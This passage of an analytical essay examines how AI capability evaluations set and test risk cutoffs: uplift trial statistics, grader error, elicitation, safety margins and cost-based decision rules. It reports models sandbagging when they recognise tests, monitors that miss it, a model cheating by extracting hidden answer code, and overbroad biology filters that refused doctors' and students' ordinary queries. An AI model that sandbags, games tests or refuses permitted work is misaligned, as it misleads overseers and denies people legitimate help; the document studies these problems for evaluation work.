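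Because there were so few successes, the researchers fitted a post hoc statistical model that pooled the results of all five laboratory tasks. They estimated that AI help multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), and that the probability of some benefit is 85.5%.

Both intervals exclude 5× comfortably and 2.8× narrowly. Applying the formula from the Opus 4 calculation to the main result raises the upper end of its interval from 2.62× to 2.83×, so whether 2.8× is excluded depends partly on the method. Neither interval excludes a doubling of the success rate or a small decline.

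These intervals also cover only chance variation among similar people doing similar work with the models of mid-2025. The participants did not have to acquire materials or set up a laboratory, and Hong and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate worst-case risk. Later models may help more, and users with greater skill might have got more out of the same models.

A trial can get more information from the same people by recording how far each of them got. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had the higher completion rate at 21 of them. They estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that models helped people progress. This is better evidence of a benefit than the count of four against five, but it is weaker than 21 out of 22 suggests because the steps are not independent, since anyone who reaches the sixth step of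 a task has already completed the first five.

In the cell culture task, a small analytical choice changed whether the result was statistically significant. Among everyone in the trial, the model group's advantage had a p-value of 0.059, just above the usual limit of 0.05. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the model has no effect.) When the researchers counted only the 128 people who had attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, success rates were 79.7% with models and 62.5% without, and the p-value fell to 0.025. The first analysis is safer in principle because random assignment makes the full groups comparable, whereas having a model might affect who keeps attending. That bias is less of a concern here because 64 people in each group met the attendance rule.

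A smaller experiment gives a much higher ratio. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience to make harmless bacteria produce a protein. On the first attempt, three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model succeeded, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. This 3× uplift is above Anthropic's 2.8× threshold, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.5× to 20×. If the model made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about a quarter of the time. Results after a second attempt are harder to use because the paper counts three successes in the control group, while its description of the attempts adds up to two.

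Romero-Severson and colleagues do not claim statistical significance. They argue that uplift studies should largely give up on formal hypothesis testing, since people vary too much and the studies will nearly always be too small. They would rather observe closely where participants get stuck and how the model helps them. In an early version of the study, for example, the model repeatedly told people to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. Such observations can help developers understand how uplift happens and where a safeguard might interrupt it, but they can't show whether uplift is above or below 2.8×, so a developer with a numerical cutoff still needs a larger trial.

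They also recommend tasks that few or none of the control group can complete, so that there is room to measure any uplift. This advice conflicts with the need for statistical power, because when almost nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio depends on one or two people, as it did in the trial by Hong and colleagues. Recording intermediate steps, as both studies did, is probably the best solution, because some steps will be neither too easy nor too hard.

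### Why "no significant difference" is not evidence of safety

An ordinary significance test measures how surprising the data would be if the model made no difference. Small trials rarely produce surprising data, even when the model makes a large difference. Suppose again that a model raises the success rate from 6.6% to 33%, making people five times as likely to succeed. A trial with ten people in each group would find a significant difference only about 11% of the time. A developer that wanted to report "no significant difference" could make that result more likely by recruiting fewer people.

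Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests instead. The evaluators first decide which range of effects would be too small to matter. They then assume that the true effect lies outside that range, and may claim that the model is safe only if the data make this assumption implausible. Equivalence testing usually involves two tests, one for each end of the range, but uplift needs only the upper one because a model that makes attackers less competent is not a safety concern.

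With 2.8× as the limit, we start by assuming that uplift is at least 2.8×, and reject that assumption if the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound for the ratio is below 2.8×. (This bound is a little lower than the top of an ordinary 95% interval, which allows for error in both directions.) A trial with very few people now won't rule out uplift of 2.8× or more, because its upper bound will be too high.

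If "±" is a standard deviation, the upper limit is 2.3× for Sonnet 4, which passes because it is below the 2.8× threshold, and 3.4× for Opus 4, which fails. The same data would not have shown that Opus 4 was above 2.8× either, so its verdict depends on whether the developer has to prove safety or someone else has to prove danger. Anthropic took on the burden of proof when it decided that Opus 4's result was too close to the threshold to rule out the need for stronger safeguards.

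The trial by Hong and colleagues also passes, since even its ordinary interval ends at 2.62×, below the 2.8× line. The comparison is reasonably fair because Anthropic had published that line before the trial began. Anthropic had also tied the line to "real-world" trials in the Sonnet 3.7 card, and laboratory work is closer to that than written plans are. But the trial was somewhat lucky to pass. If the model were useless and both groups succeeded 6.6% of the time, a trial would need about 290 people per group to have a 95% chance of ruling out 2.8×. This trial had 76 or 77 per group, which gave it about an even chance, and it passed partly because the model group happened to do slightly worse.

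The value of an equivalence test depends on its limit. If a developer set the limit at 10×, a dangerous model could pass after only a small trial. This is one more reason to derive the limit from a risk model rather than from the size of the trial the developer can run.

### Should evaluators correct for multiple comparisons?

If a useless model undergoes ten independent tests at the 5% level, the chance that at least one comes out significant is 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a result counts as significant only if it reaches the 0.5% level. This brings the overall chance of a false alarm back to about 5%. But a test that had 80% power before the correction has only about 50% afterwards.

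OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, a text-based study from January 2024, prompted an early argument over this trade-off. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, objected that the study's correction for multiple comparisons could make a real effect look like noise.

Researchers have since disagreed about whether to correct for multiple tests, and how strictly. At Amazon, Gupta and colleagues applied the Bonferroni correction to their ratings of attack plans. Vaccaro and colleagues consider such strict corrections dangerous because they can hide real risks, and want researchers to report results with and without a more lenient correction. Hong and colleagues made no correction across their individual laboratory tasks because, they argue, each one tests a separate skill. A Bonferroni correction for the four tasks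 they tested this way would have lowered the significance threshold to 0.0125, and the cell culture result, with a p-value of 0.025, would no longer have counted as significant.

These choices partly reflect different decision rules. In Amazon's study, a model could show material uplift on any one of many measures, so without a correction, a harmless model would have had many chances to trigger the rule by luck. If the researchers had been trying to show that the model was safe, the same correction would have made the test less cautious, because it makes danger harder to detect.

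Vaccaro and colleagues' advice to report both corrected and uncorrected results seems right, since a developer can then treat an uncorrected result as a reason to investigate and a corrected one as firmer evidence of uplift. A developer that wants to claim safety on all ten measures could run an equivalence test on each at the 5% level without a correction. A model that is dangerous on even one measure would have to pass the test for that measure, which happens at most 5% of the time. The drawback is that a harmless model also has to pass all ten tests, so it is more likely to fail by chance than if it faced only one.

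Rules that require several positive results lose power in a similar way. Suppose a model gives uplift, but a developer will count it only if two tests both detect it. If each test has 80% power and the tests are independent, the chance that both detect it is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. The chance of missing the uplift therefore rises from 20% with one test to 36% with two. Each test would need about 89% power to keep the overall power at 80%.

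Amazon's rule has this form because it requires a gain both when people write plans with the model and when they use it to revise plans. The two comparisons share some first-day plans, so they are not independent. If those plans happen to be poor, both gains will look larger. If each test has 80% power, their joint power would therefore probably be between 64% and 80%.

The two comparisons may disagree for reasons other than chance. Gupta and colleagues found significant changes in opposite directions in at least one domain, and they take this as a sign that writing a plan and improving one are different abilities. If so, a model could give real uplift in one ability and still not meet the rule.

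The rule's 10% minimum creates a further problem that a larger trial can't solve. If a model's true gain is exactly 10% of the scale, random error will put the measured gain below the minimum about half the time, however many people take part. A larger trial does narrow the range of true gains for which the verdict is uncertain.

### When the graders are the source of error

None of these calculations allow for grading mistakes. In its trial of Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic used two groups of participants, its own employees and people recruited by an outside company. With the model, the employees' average score rose from 27% to 57% and the outsiders' rose from 24% to 50%, an uplift of about 2.1× in both groups. This suggests that the ratio did not depend much on who took part. But Deloitte graded both groups' plans, so any fault in its rubric could have affected both ratios.

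Deloitte's later revision of the rubric lowered Sonnet 3.7's uplift ratio by more than a quarter, to 1.53×. If the old rubric would have raised Opus 4's ratio by the same proportion, its 2.53× would have been about 3.5×, well above the 2.8× threshold. But there is no particular reason to expect the same proportion for a different model.

A uniformly strict grader raises the ratio between two groups' scores, just as removing easy points from the test does. Marking every plan in the Opus 4 trial five points lower would have made the uplift 2.9×, and marking every plan five points higher would have made it about 2.3×. Amazon's comparison of differences avoids this problem if strict and lenient graders mark similar shares of both groups' plans.

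Graders can also disagree about a single plan. Gupta and colleagues called in an extra expert when two scores were at least 3 points apart on the 11-point scale, or at least 30 percentage points apart on an estimate of likelihood. Two experts could therefore differ by 29 points without triggering a review, although a gain of 10 points met the minimum for material uplift. These disagreements largely cancel out when researchers average over dozens of plans, as Amazon's did, but much less in a group of nine.

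Laboratory trials can avoid most of this error because instruments can measure the outcome. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, staff assessed samples mostly against numerical criteria, without knowing which group each sample came from. Those criteria could still be set too high or too low, but nobody had to judge how convincing a plan was.

Grader error matters more when a result is close to the cutoff. Anthropic first reported that Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the experts on 17 of the 33 questions about biological weapons, then reported 18 for the same model in the later card. If we treat the 33 questions as a sample from a larger set, a score of 17 has a 95% interval of about 11 to 23. The cutoff was 27, so neither an extra point from a generous grader nor a lucky choice of questions would have changed the verdict.

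## What if the test understates the model?

A larger trial reduces random error, but it can't correct bias, a fault that pushes every result in the same direction. If evaluators stop a model before it has finished working, even a thousand runs will only give a precise estimate of its performance when stopped early. Downward bias is the main worry in a rule-out test, because it can make a dangerous model look safe. It can arise because evaluators give the model poor prompts or tools, or too small a computing budget. The model may also recognise the test and hold back. Even a fair score can go out of date, because people find better ways of using a model after its release.

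### Getting the model's best work

A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it the task, lets it run commands and manages its memory. Changing the scaffold can change the result as much as changing the model. In November 2025, METR measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's own scaffold and less than an hour with OpenAI's Codex scaffold, although the tasks were not quite the same. An evaluator who had tried only OpenAI's scaffold would have badly underestimated the model.

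METR also checked whether the token limit was holding the model back (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). It allowed 32 million tokens per attempt and found only modest gains beyond 5 million, which is good evidence that a higher limit would not have helped much. It is weaker evidence about scaffolds nobody had tried. For those, METR relied on OpenAI's assurance that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically.

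Attackers may try harder than evaluators do. Anthropic's May 2025 policy required its researchers to test models without safety training, and to consider what a realistic attacker could add through better software, further training and expert prompting. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also calls for conservative tests, because outsiders may put far more effort into drawing out a capability than the company puts into assessing it. It makes an exception for AI research, where Google doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than its own staff. For that threshold, the company may use its own rate of progress as evidence.

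### The review of Claude Mythos 5.1

Understating a model's abilities matters more when the model is close to a threshold, because the same error is then more likely to change the verdict. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, its threshold for replacing the rare experts needed for novel weapons, but called this judgement much less clear than for previous models. When it released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, it made the same judgement "with some uncertainty".

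Outside reviewers who examined the public evidence that September agreed that Mythos 5.1 was unlikely to have crossed CB-2. But they suspected that one automated test, on modelling and designing biological sequences, had not shown the model's best performance. Human participants could spend two to three hours on the task, while the model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and one million tokens. The reviewers priced the tokens at $50 and a specialist's time at $150 to $250 an hour, and estimated that the humans had 2 to 10 times the resources. At those prices, two to three hours of a specialist's time would cost $300 to $750, or 6 to 15 times as much as the tokens, so the gap may be larger than they estimated.

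A gap in cost doesn't show that the model would have scored higher with more tokens. To find out, Anthropic could run the test at several budgets and check whether the score levels off, as METR did with Codex-Max. The reviewers asked for this check, a larger budget, or a justification of the existing budget.

They also worried about how much the finding depended on a few people's opinions. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the human-run evaluations, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. Recruiting more experts would reduce the effect of random differences between judges, but it would reduce bias only if the new experts had different backgrounds and methods, because chemists with the same blind spot will make the same mistakes.

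METR's external testing supported Anthropic's finding on automated AI research, but Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of chemical and biological risk. The reviewers thought that a third party should at least see the unpublished data and ask follow-up questions, as SecureBio had done for one of Anthropic's risk reports. That would catch mistakes in reasoning, but it might not catch weak elicitation, because an assessor who reads the same low scores may draw the same wrong conclusion. Someone outside the company would have to run their own tests to catch weak elicitation.

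### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. METR expected that Codex-Max could easily tell when it was working on one of METR's tasks. To look for sandbagging, METR examined 81 transcripts that included the model's written reasoning. Its monitoring software flagged seven, and human reviewers judged all seven to be false alarms. The same monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging, so it would probably miss some real ones. METR conceded that it might find no direct evidence even if the model were holding back.

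METR's better argument was that the time horizon fitted the trend from earlier models, the scores on other benchmarks, and OpenAI's expectations from the computing power used in training. To mislead METR, the model would have had to hold back by a similar amount across many different tests. METR thought such an unreliable model was unlikely to manage that without leaving traces.

This argument will be harder to make about more capable models. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and took this as weak evidence that the model might be harder to monitor. Anthropic found no sandbagging when it monitored the model's use inside the company. METR (2026) called some overt misbehaviour by an OpenAI model reassuring, because it showed that OpenAI's monitoring could catch such behaviour. If later models seemed to misbehave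 much less, METR might worry more, because they could have learned to evade detection, though they could also be better behaved. METR thinks that telling these explanations apart requires deep access to a developer's internal systems, which evaluators don't get in an ordinary test before release.

### When the model cheats

The OpenAI model was GPT-5.6 Sol, and its cheating made its horizon almost impossible to measure. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits faults in the test environment, or uses methods that the task forbids, instead of solving the task. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. It then calculated the horizon in three ways.

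| How METR scored the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval | Compared with 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Below, but the interval extends above |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Above, but the interval extends below |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | Above |

The 20 hours in the last column comes from the Codex-Max report, in which METR considered two dangers: AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold, and AI that acquires resources and evades shutdown. METR judged that either would require a horizon longer than 20 hours. It did not say at what horizon it would become concerned, so 20 hours is a rule-out cutoff with no matching rule-in cutoff.

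By that standard, Sol is below the cutoff if METR counts cheating attempts as failures, and above it if METR counts them as successes or discards them. The comparison is approximate because METR used a newer version of its task suite for Sol. Scoring mattered much less for Codex-Max. METR confirmed cheating in 14 of its 385 runs, and counting those runs as successes raised the horizon only from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes.

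Each way of scoring cheating has a flaw. Counting it as failure understates a model that could have done the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. If METR caught all the cheating, Sol's honest performance should lie between the results of the first and last methods, but a range of 11 to 270 hours is far too wide to be useful. It would be better to fix the faults in the tasks and run them again. Clearer instructions might also help, since METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat.

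METR did not treat any of the three numbers as a robust measurement, but it still concluded that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the 11.3-hour figure would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, which fits METR's view that Sol was not far ahead of other models. But that figure is one of the three in doubt. The benchmark scores came from OpenAI, and a trend can't rule out a sudden break from it. METR's conclusion is probably right, but a clean measurement would have supported it much better.

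### How wide should the margin be?

Developers can allow for such errors by setting an alert threshold below the level that worries them, with the gap serving as a safety margin. Google DeepMind (2024) planned from the beginning to test often enough to have warning before a model reached one of its critical capability levels. Under its current framework, it designs each alert threshold to flag that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. If progress becomes too fast for the margin, it can test more often or adjust the threshold.

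Anthropic's May 2025 policy called for retesting when a model's improvement on relevant tests was equivalent to training with at least four times as much computing power, or when six months of improvements in further training and elicitation had accumulated. Evaluators had to judge whether a model was likely to cross a threshold if better tools became widely available, and to forecast how much scores would rise before the next round. Anthropic admitted these forecasts were informal. If a model was just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the fourfold increase. Testing sooner in this way has the same effect as widening the margin.

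For a quantity that grows at a steady rate, such as a time horizon, the size of the margin follows from simple arithmetic. Let L be the level of concern, t the months until the next test, and d the months it takes the horizon to double. Let e be the factor by which better tools might lengthen the horizon of the same model. The alert threshold is:

A = L / (2^(t/d) × e)

Suppose L is 20 hours, developers test every six months, and better tools add nothing, so e is 1. METR considered two trends, with doubling times of four and seven months. The alert threshold is about 7 hours with the faster trend and 11 hours with the slower one. If better tools could instead lengthen the horizon by half, the threshold with the faster trend would be 4.7 hours. More frequent testing allows a narrower margin. The system cards for Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 are about ten weeks apart, and testing at that interval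 would raise the faster trend's threshold from 7 to 13 hours if better tools add nothing.

These figures allow only for the expected gain. If the actual gain is equally likely to be larger or smaller, a model just below the alert threshold has an even chance of passing the level of concern before anyone tests its successor. A cautious developer should therefore plan for an unusually large gain. METR did this for Codex-Max by combining uncertainty about the model's horizon with uncertainty about the growth rate. It also assumed that OpenAI might have had equally capable models in internal use 60 days earlier, and took a projection near the top of the range. That projection was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, about five times the measured horizon. Dividing 20 hours by five gives an alert threshold of 4 hours, and Codex-Max was below it.

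The margin was smaller than that suggests. METR also tried removing seven faulty tasks and counting the cheating as success, which raised the horizon to 5 hours 15 minutes. METR still considered this far from concerning for the model itself, but multiplying it by the same factor of five gives about 26 hours, over the 20 hours that METR had judged safe. Sol has no margin even on its lowest estimate of 11.3 hours, which in six months would grow to 32 hours on the faster trend and just over 20 on the slower one.

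Test scores with a maximum can't keep doubling, so their margin has to be in points. The exam for Heron, the invented model used earlier, has a cutoff of 60. If successive models usually gain up to 10 points between tests, and better prompting could add 5, the alert threshold should be 45.

A margin is also hard to track when the framework used to measure it changes. In its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Google DeepMind says that an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached the alert threshold for CBRN weapons. The company could not at first rule out that the model had also reached the critical level, but later analysis convinced it that the model had not. Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold, even though it scored higher than Deep Think on some biology questions. Google DeepMind had revised its framework between the two assessments, and it describes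 the new version as better calibrated to real-world harm. That may well be true, but because of the revision, nobody can compare the two results directly to see whether the margin is shrinking.

The current framework allows further changes of this kind. If a model reaches an alert threshold but Google DeepMind judges the risk acceptable and the critical level still distant, its response may include updating the alert threshold. This is reasonable if the first threshold was too low, but a developer that moved the alert each time a model reached it could gradually use up its safety margin.

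### Cutoffs that every model passes

A cutoff is saturated when every new model passes it, so it no longer separates one model from another. The Virology Capabilities Test's 22.1% cutoff was already saturated with Claude Opus 4, and later models score well above it. *Section 2*, an outside summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports scores between 40% and 57% for the models it compares.

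The long virology tasks are worse, with almost no room left for a better model to score higher. In the same comparison, models scored between 79% and 100%, and nearly all reached the 80% that Anthropic once used as a rule-in cutoff. A test can also reach its practical limit well before 100%, because the last unsolved tasks are often faulty. When METR removed its seven faulty tasks without changing how it scored cheating, Codex-Max's horizon rose from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes.

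The usual remedy is a harder test, but if it is much harder, a model can improve without either test showing it. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the first version of Google DeepMind's cybersecurity benchmark, but completed none of the 13 in the second version from start to finish. The company concluded that the model had met the alert threshold but not the critical level. The first version has little room to show further progress, and the second may not show any until a model can complete a whole challenge. Recording partial progress on the harder challenges would help to show improvement before then.

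Saturation also makes a positive result difficult to interpret. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run online influence campaigns, and the model scored in the range associated with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and measured the effect on simulated people. Those are good reasons for doubt, but if high scores don't count as evidence and no model scores low, the developer needs another test to determine whether a model has reached the threshold.

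For biology, much of that burden has shifted to trials and expert reviews, which are slow and involve few people. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 noted that Anthropic had apparently introduced no new automated test for CB-2 since May 2026, and warned that expert reviews might not keep up with faster releases. Trials can still provide useful detail when average scores don't. In the virology trial described in *Section 2*, people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for people using Claude Opus 4.6. That count can still fall as far as zero, so it can be used to measure improvement in the next model.

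## Where should the cutoff sit when both errors are costly?

The right cutoff depends on how much harm each error would do. Even careful testing can leave evaluators unsure whether a model is over a capability threshold, and the developer still has to decide whether to add safeguards. If it waits for proof, it may release a dangerous model without them, but if it acts on every suspicion, it will restrict many harmless models.

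### The expected-cost rule

Suppose that a set of safeguards costs C, and that a dangerous model without them would cause an expected loss of L. The safeguards would avert a fraction e of that loss. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, the expected cost of doing nothing is p·L, and the expected cost of applying the safeguards is C + p·(1 − e)·L. Applying them is cheaper when:

p > C/(e·L)

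If safeguards cost C = 1 and avert a fraction e = 0.5 of a loss L = 100, they are worth using when the probability p is above 2%. At 5%, they would avert an expected loss of 2.5, which is more than they cost, but at 1% they would avert only 0.5. The score cutoff should therefore sit where the test evidence puts p at 2%.

A developer that thinks a model is 95% likely to be harmless should therefore still apply safeguards in this example. This is why "we cannot rule it out" can be a good reason to act. In Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the safeguards cover models that have crossed the CBRN threshold and those for which crossing "has not been ruled out". OpenAI used almost the same words about Astra in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). But evaluators can hardly ever rule anything out completely, so the phrase needs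 to come with a probability. If the remaining probability is one in a million, the rule does not call for safeguards.

Doctors use the same reasoning to decide when to treat a patient. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* traces the idea to 1975, when Pauker and Kassirer described the therapeutic threshold, the probability of disease at which a clinician is indifferent between treating and not treating. De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, give the general formula as H/(H + B), where H is the harm of treating a healthy patient and B is the net benefit of treating a sick one. For an AI model, H is C and B is e·L − C, since the developer pays for the safeguards whether or not the model is dangerous, and the formula reduces to C/(e·L).

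The rule assumes that a model is either dangerous or harmless, but uplift comes in degrees. A test result that makes danger more likely usually also suggests that the danger would be greater, so p and L tend to rise together. *The threshold model revisited* considers the same problem in medicine, where the probability of disease and the value of the outcomes may depend on each other. A developer can roughly account for this by re-estimating L after each important result.

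### What a miss costs

For biology, the most usable figure for L comes from Righetti's model of lone attackers who try to start an epidemic. He estimated that AI able to coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning would add about 12,000 expected deaths a year, which he valued at roughly $100 billion. If the example's units are billions of dollars a year, L = 100 matches his estimate. A safeguard that costs $1 billion a year and halves the risk is then worth applying once the probability reaches 2%.

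Righetti's estimate of total deaths with such AI is very uncertain, with a 90% range of 1,200 to 305,000 a year. At his value per death, 1,000 extra deaths a year would give a cutoff of 24%, and 100,000 would give 0.24%. The range is also skewed upward. Its upper end is about 22 times his central estimate of 14,000, and its lower end is about a twelfth of it. The rule depends on the average loss, which is usually well above the middle of a skewed distribution like this, so a developer that uses the central estimate will probably set its cutoff too high.

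The value of e is a little easier to estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* considers AI that helps half of non-experts make a flu virus. Its median forecasts imply that protection against jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) and compulsory screening by DNA suppliers would together remove about nine-tenths of the extra epidemic risk from such AI. A developer acting alone can't achieve all of that reduction, because only a government can compel DNA suppliers to screen. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) proposes estimating the developer's share from tests of its own safeguards. The developer would try to show that the protected model poses no more risk than a less capable model without safeguards.

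The public bears most of L, while the developer bears a large part of C. If a developer expected to bear only a tenth of the loss from an attack and considered only its own interests, it would set the cutoff at 20% instead of 2%. So a developer could follow the rule honestly and still choose a cutoff that is much too high for everyone else.

### What a false alarm costs

False alarms are easier to count. In January 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers* described filters that Anthropic trained to block help with dangerous weapons. The filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a random sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 more refusals, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

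A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a newer system flagged 0.05% of live traffic. It also used less than a fortieth of the compute of an intermediate version, which had used about 50% more than the older filters. If those older filters used about as much compute as the January 2025 ones, the new system's compute overhead would be around 1%.

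The 0.05% is an average over all users, most of whom never ask about pathogens. If one conversation in 100 concerned biology and all the blocks fell on those, 5% of biology conversations would be affected. On a set of difficult biology questions, the filters in Anthropic's 2025 report had a false-positive rate of 17.9%. After Anthropic retrained them on new jailbreaks, successful attacks in its test data fell from 11% to 0.53%, but the false-positive rate rose to 21.5%. The retraining was probably worthwhile, though the added false positives fell on biologists and students.

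Anthropic later accepted far more false alarms than this when it released Claude Fable 5. It blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to a less capable model. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) collected complaints that July, including one from a doctor whose request for the top unanswered questions in cancer research had failed. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that blocked about 85% fewer queries in the company's own tests. Professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, although it matters more to medicine than basic questions about caterpillars.

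Anthropic defended the broad filter by arguing that waiting for a more precise one would have delayed general access to the model by weeks or months for people in every field. A crude safeguard can therefore be the better choice if it allows an earlier release and the developer refines it afterwards.

A filter can raise fewer false alarms because it has become more accurate or because its cutoff has moved. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the newer model's cybersecurity safeguards block 60% fewer harmless requests, partly because the company now lets people use the model to find software vulnerabilities. That part of the reduction comes from moving the cutoff, which may have raised the risk of missing harmful requests.

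Hidden safeguards do extra harm because users can't tell why their results are poor and don't know to look for another tool. Fable 5 originally had invisible limits on requests to help develop advanced AI models. Anthropic made them visible after protests and told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff".

Monitoring AI agents takes more computing than filtering chat, because the monitor has to examine long sequences of actions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the monitored activity. It also reports that stronger security brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", including a two-week pause in some training.

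Nobody has added up these costs in the same units as L. Anthropic wrote in its 2025 report that confident numbers for catastrophic risk were not yet feasible. But it also declined to read its policy as requiring measures with "disproportionate costs relative to their benefits", which is the same comparison the rule makes, but without numbers. If the company wrote down even rough numbers, others could see which cost it thinks is larger.

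### Different safeguards, different cutoffs

C and e are specific to each safeguard, so each safeguard has its own cutoff. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives a medical parallel. Clinicians may treat possible malaria even when it isn't very probable, because the disease can kill quickly, but they want to be nearly certain of cancer before they start chemotherapy.

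The table applies the same idea to an invented model with L = 100. Each row adds a measure to those above it, so the cutoff depends only on the extra cost and the extra share of the loss averted.

| Measure added | Extra cost | Extra share of loss averted | Cutoff for p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | 0.1 | 20% | 0.5% |
| Filter on dangerous requests | 1 | 50% | 2% |
| Access for vetted users only | 4 | 20% | 20% |
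| No release | 8 | 10% | 80% |

A developer that is 5% sure the model is dangerous should monitor it and filter its answers, but should not restrict it to vetted users. Blocking the release makes sense only when the developer is at least 80% sure, because the other measures will already have removed nine-tenths of the risk. If neither the filter nor the vetting worked, blocking the release would cost 13 more than monitoring alone and avert the remaining 80% of the loss, so the cutoff for blocking would fall to about 16%. The case for blocking a release therefore depends on how well the other measures work as well as on how capable the model is.

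Cheap safeguards should also come early because developers can usually undo them. If later tests show that a model is harmless, the developer can remove a filter after a few weeks, but researchers can't recover months lost to a halt. Releasing a model's weights is the hardest step to reverse. Copies stay in circulation even if a later test shows that the model is dangerous, so L has to include harm in later years.

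OpenAI gave a graded response to Astra, continuing smaller-scale work under stricter controls while holding back larger training runs. It restarted one of those larger runs on 28 August.

### When is another test worth its cost?

A developer can also postpone the choice and run another test. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) replaces the single cutoff with two. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower cutoff and treats without further testing above the upper one. The doctor tests only between the two, and then follows the result.

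Suppose the developer of Heron, the invented model with a 1.5× uplift ratio, thinks there is a 2% chance that the model is dangerous. A new test would flag 90% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones. If it flags Heron, the probability rises to about 8%, which is above the filter's cutoff of 2% and justifies the filter. If it doesn't, the probability falls to about 0.25%, and the developer can do without the filter. But if the developer's initial estimate were 20%, a reassuring result would lower it only to 3%, still above the cutoff, so the developer should apply the filter without waiting for the test.

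The two cutoffs follow from the same costs. Let s be the share of dangerous models that the test flags and f the share of harmless ones. Write B for e·L − C, the net benefit of protecting a dangerous model. De Rooij and colleagues' formulas then become:

lower cutoff = f·C / (f·C + s·B)

upper cutoff = (1 − f)·C / [(1 − f)·C + (1 − s)·B]

With C = 1 and B = 49, the middle zone runs from 0.45% to 14%. These limits are probabilities, whereas the 50% and 80% that Anthropic once used were test scores. The zone widens as the test gets better. If the test caught 99% of dangerous models and wrongly flagged only 5% of harmless ones, the zone would run from 0.1% to 66%.

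Within the zone, the test is worth as much as it reduces the expected loss. At a probability of 2%, Heron's developer expects to lose 2 whether or not it applies the filter. If it runs the test first and follows the result, it expects to lose about 1.3, so the test is worth up to 0.7. At 10%, the test is worth only 0.2, because the developer would probably apply the filter anyway. If the expense or delay of testing outweighs the reduction in expected loss, the test isn't worth running, even when the probability is inside the zone.

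People can therefore learn a great deal from a study that is useless for a particular decision. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters about a laboratory trial. The trial slightly lowered the forecasters' median estimate of outbreak risk and brought their estimates closer together. The lower median would not have changed the decision of a developer whose cutoff was far from it. The narrower spread may have been more useful, because people whose estimates had been on opposite sides of a cutoff could now agree on what to do.

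A single cutoff forces the developer to treat a model at 1.9% and one at 2.1% in opposite ways, although the developer can barely tell them apart. With two cutoffs, the developer can focus further testing on these borderline cases. Cunningham and colleagues' filter works on the same principle. In one version, a cheap first stage checked every conversation and passed about 10% of them to a more accurate second stage. The first stage could flag conversations on weak evidence because flagging one did not mean refusing it. That version cost 5.4 times less to run than a single-stage filter with similar resistance to jailbreaks, although much of the saving came from a more efficient second-stage model.

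The developer also needs a rule for what happens while it waits, because otherwise a middle zone can become an excuse for doing nothing. In OpenAI's internal monitoring, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false positive. For a model awaiting release, the equivalent would be to apply the less burdensome safeguards during the extra testing and remove them if the result is reassuring.

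### Should there be warning levels below the threshold?

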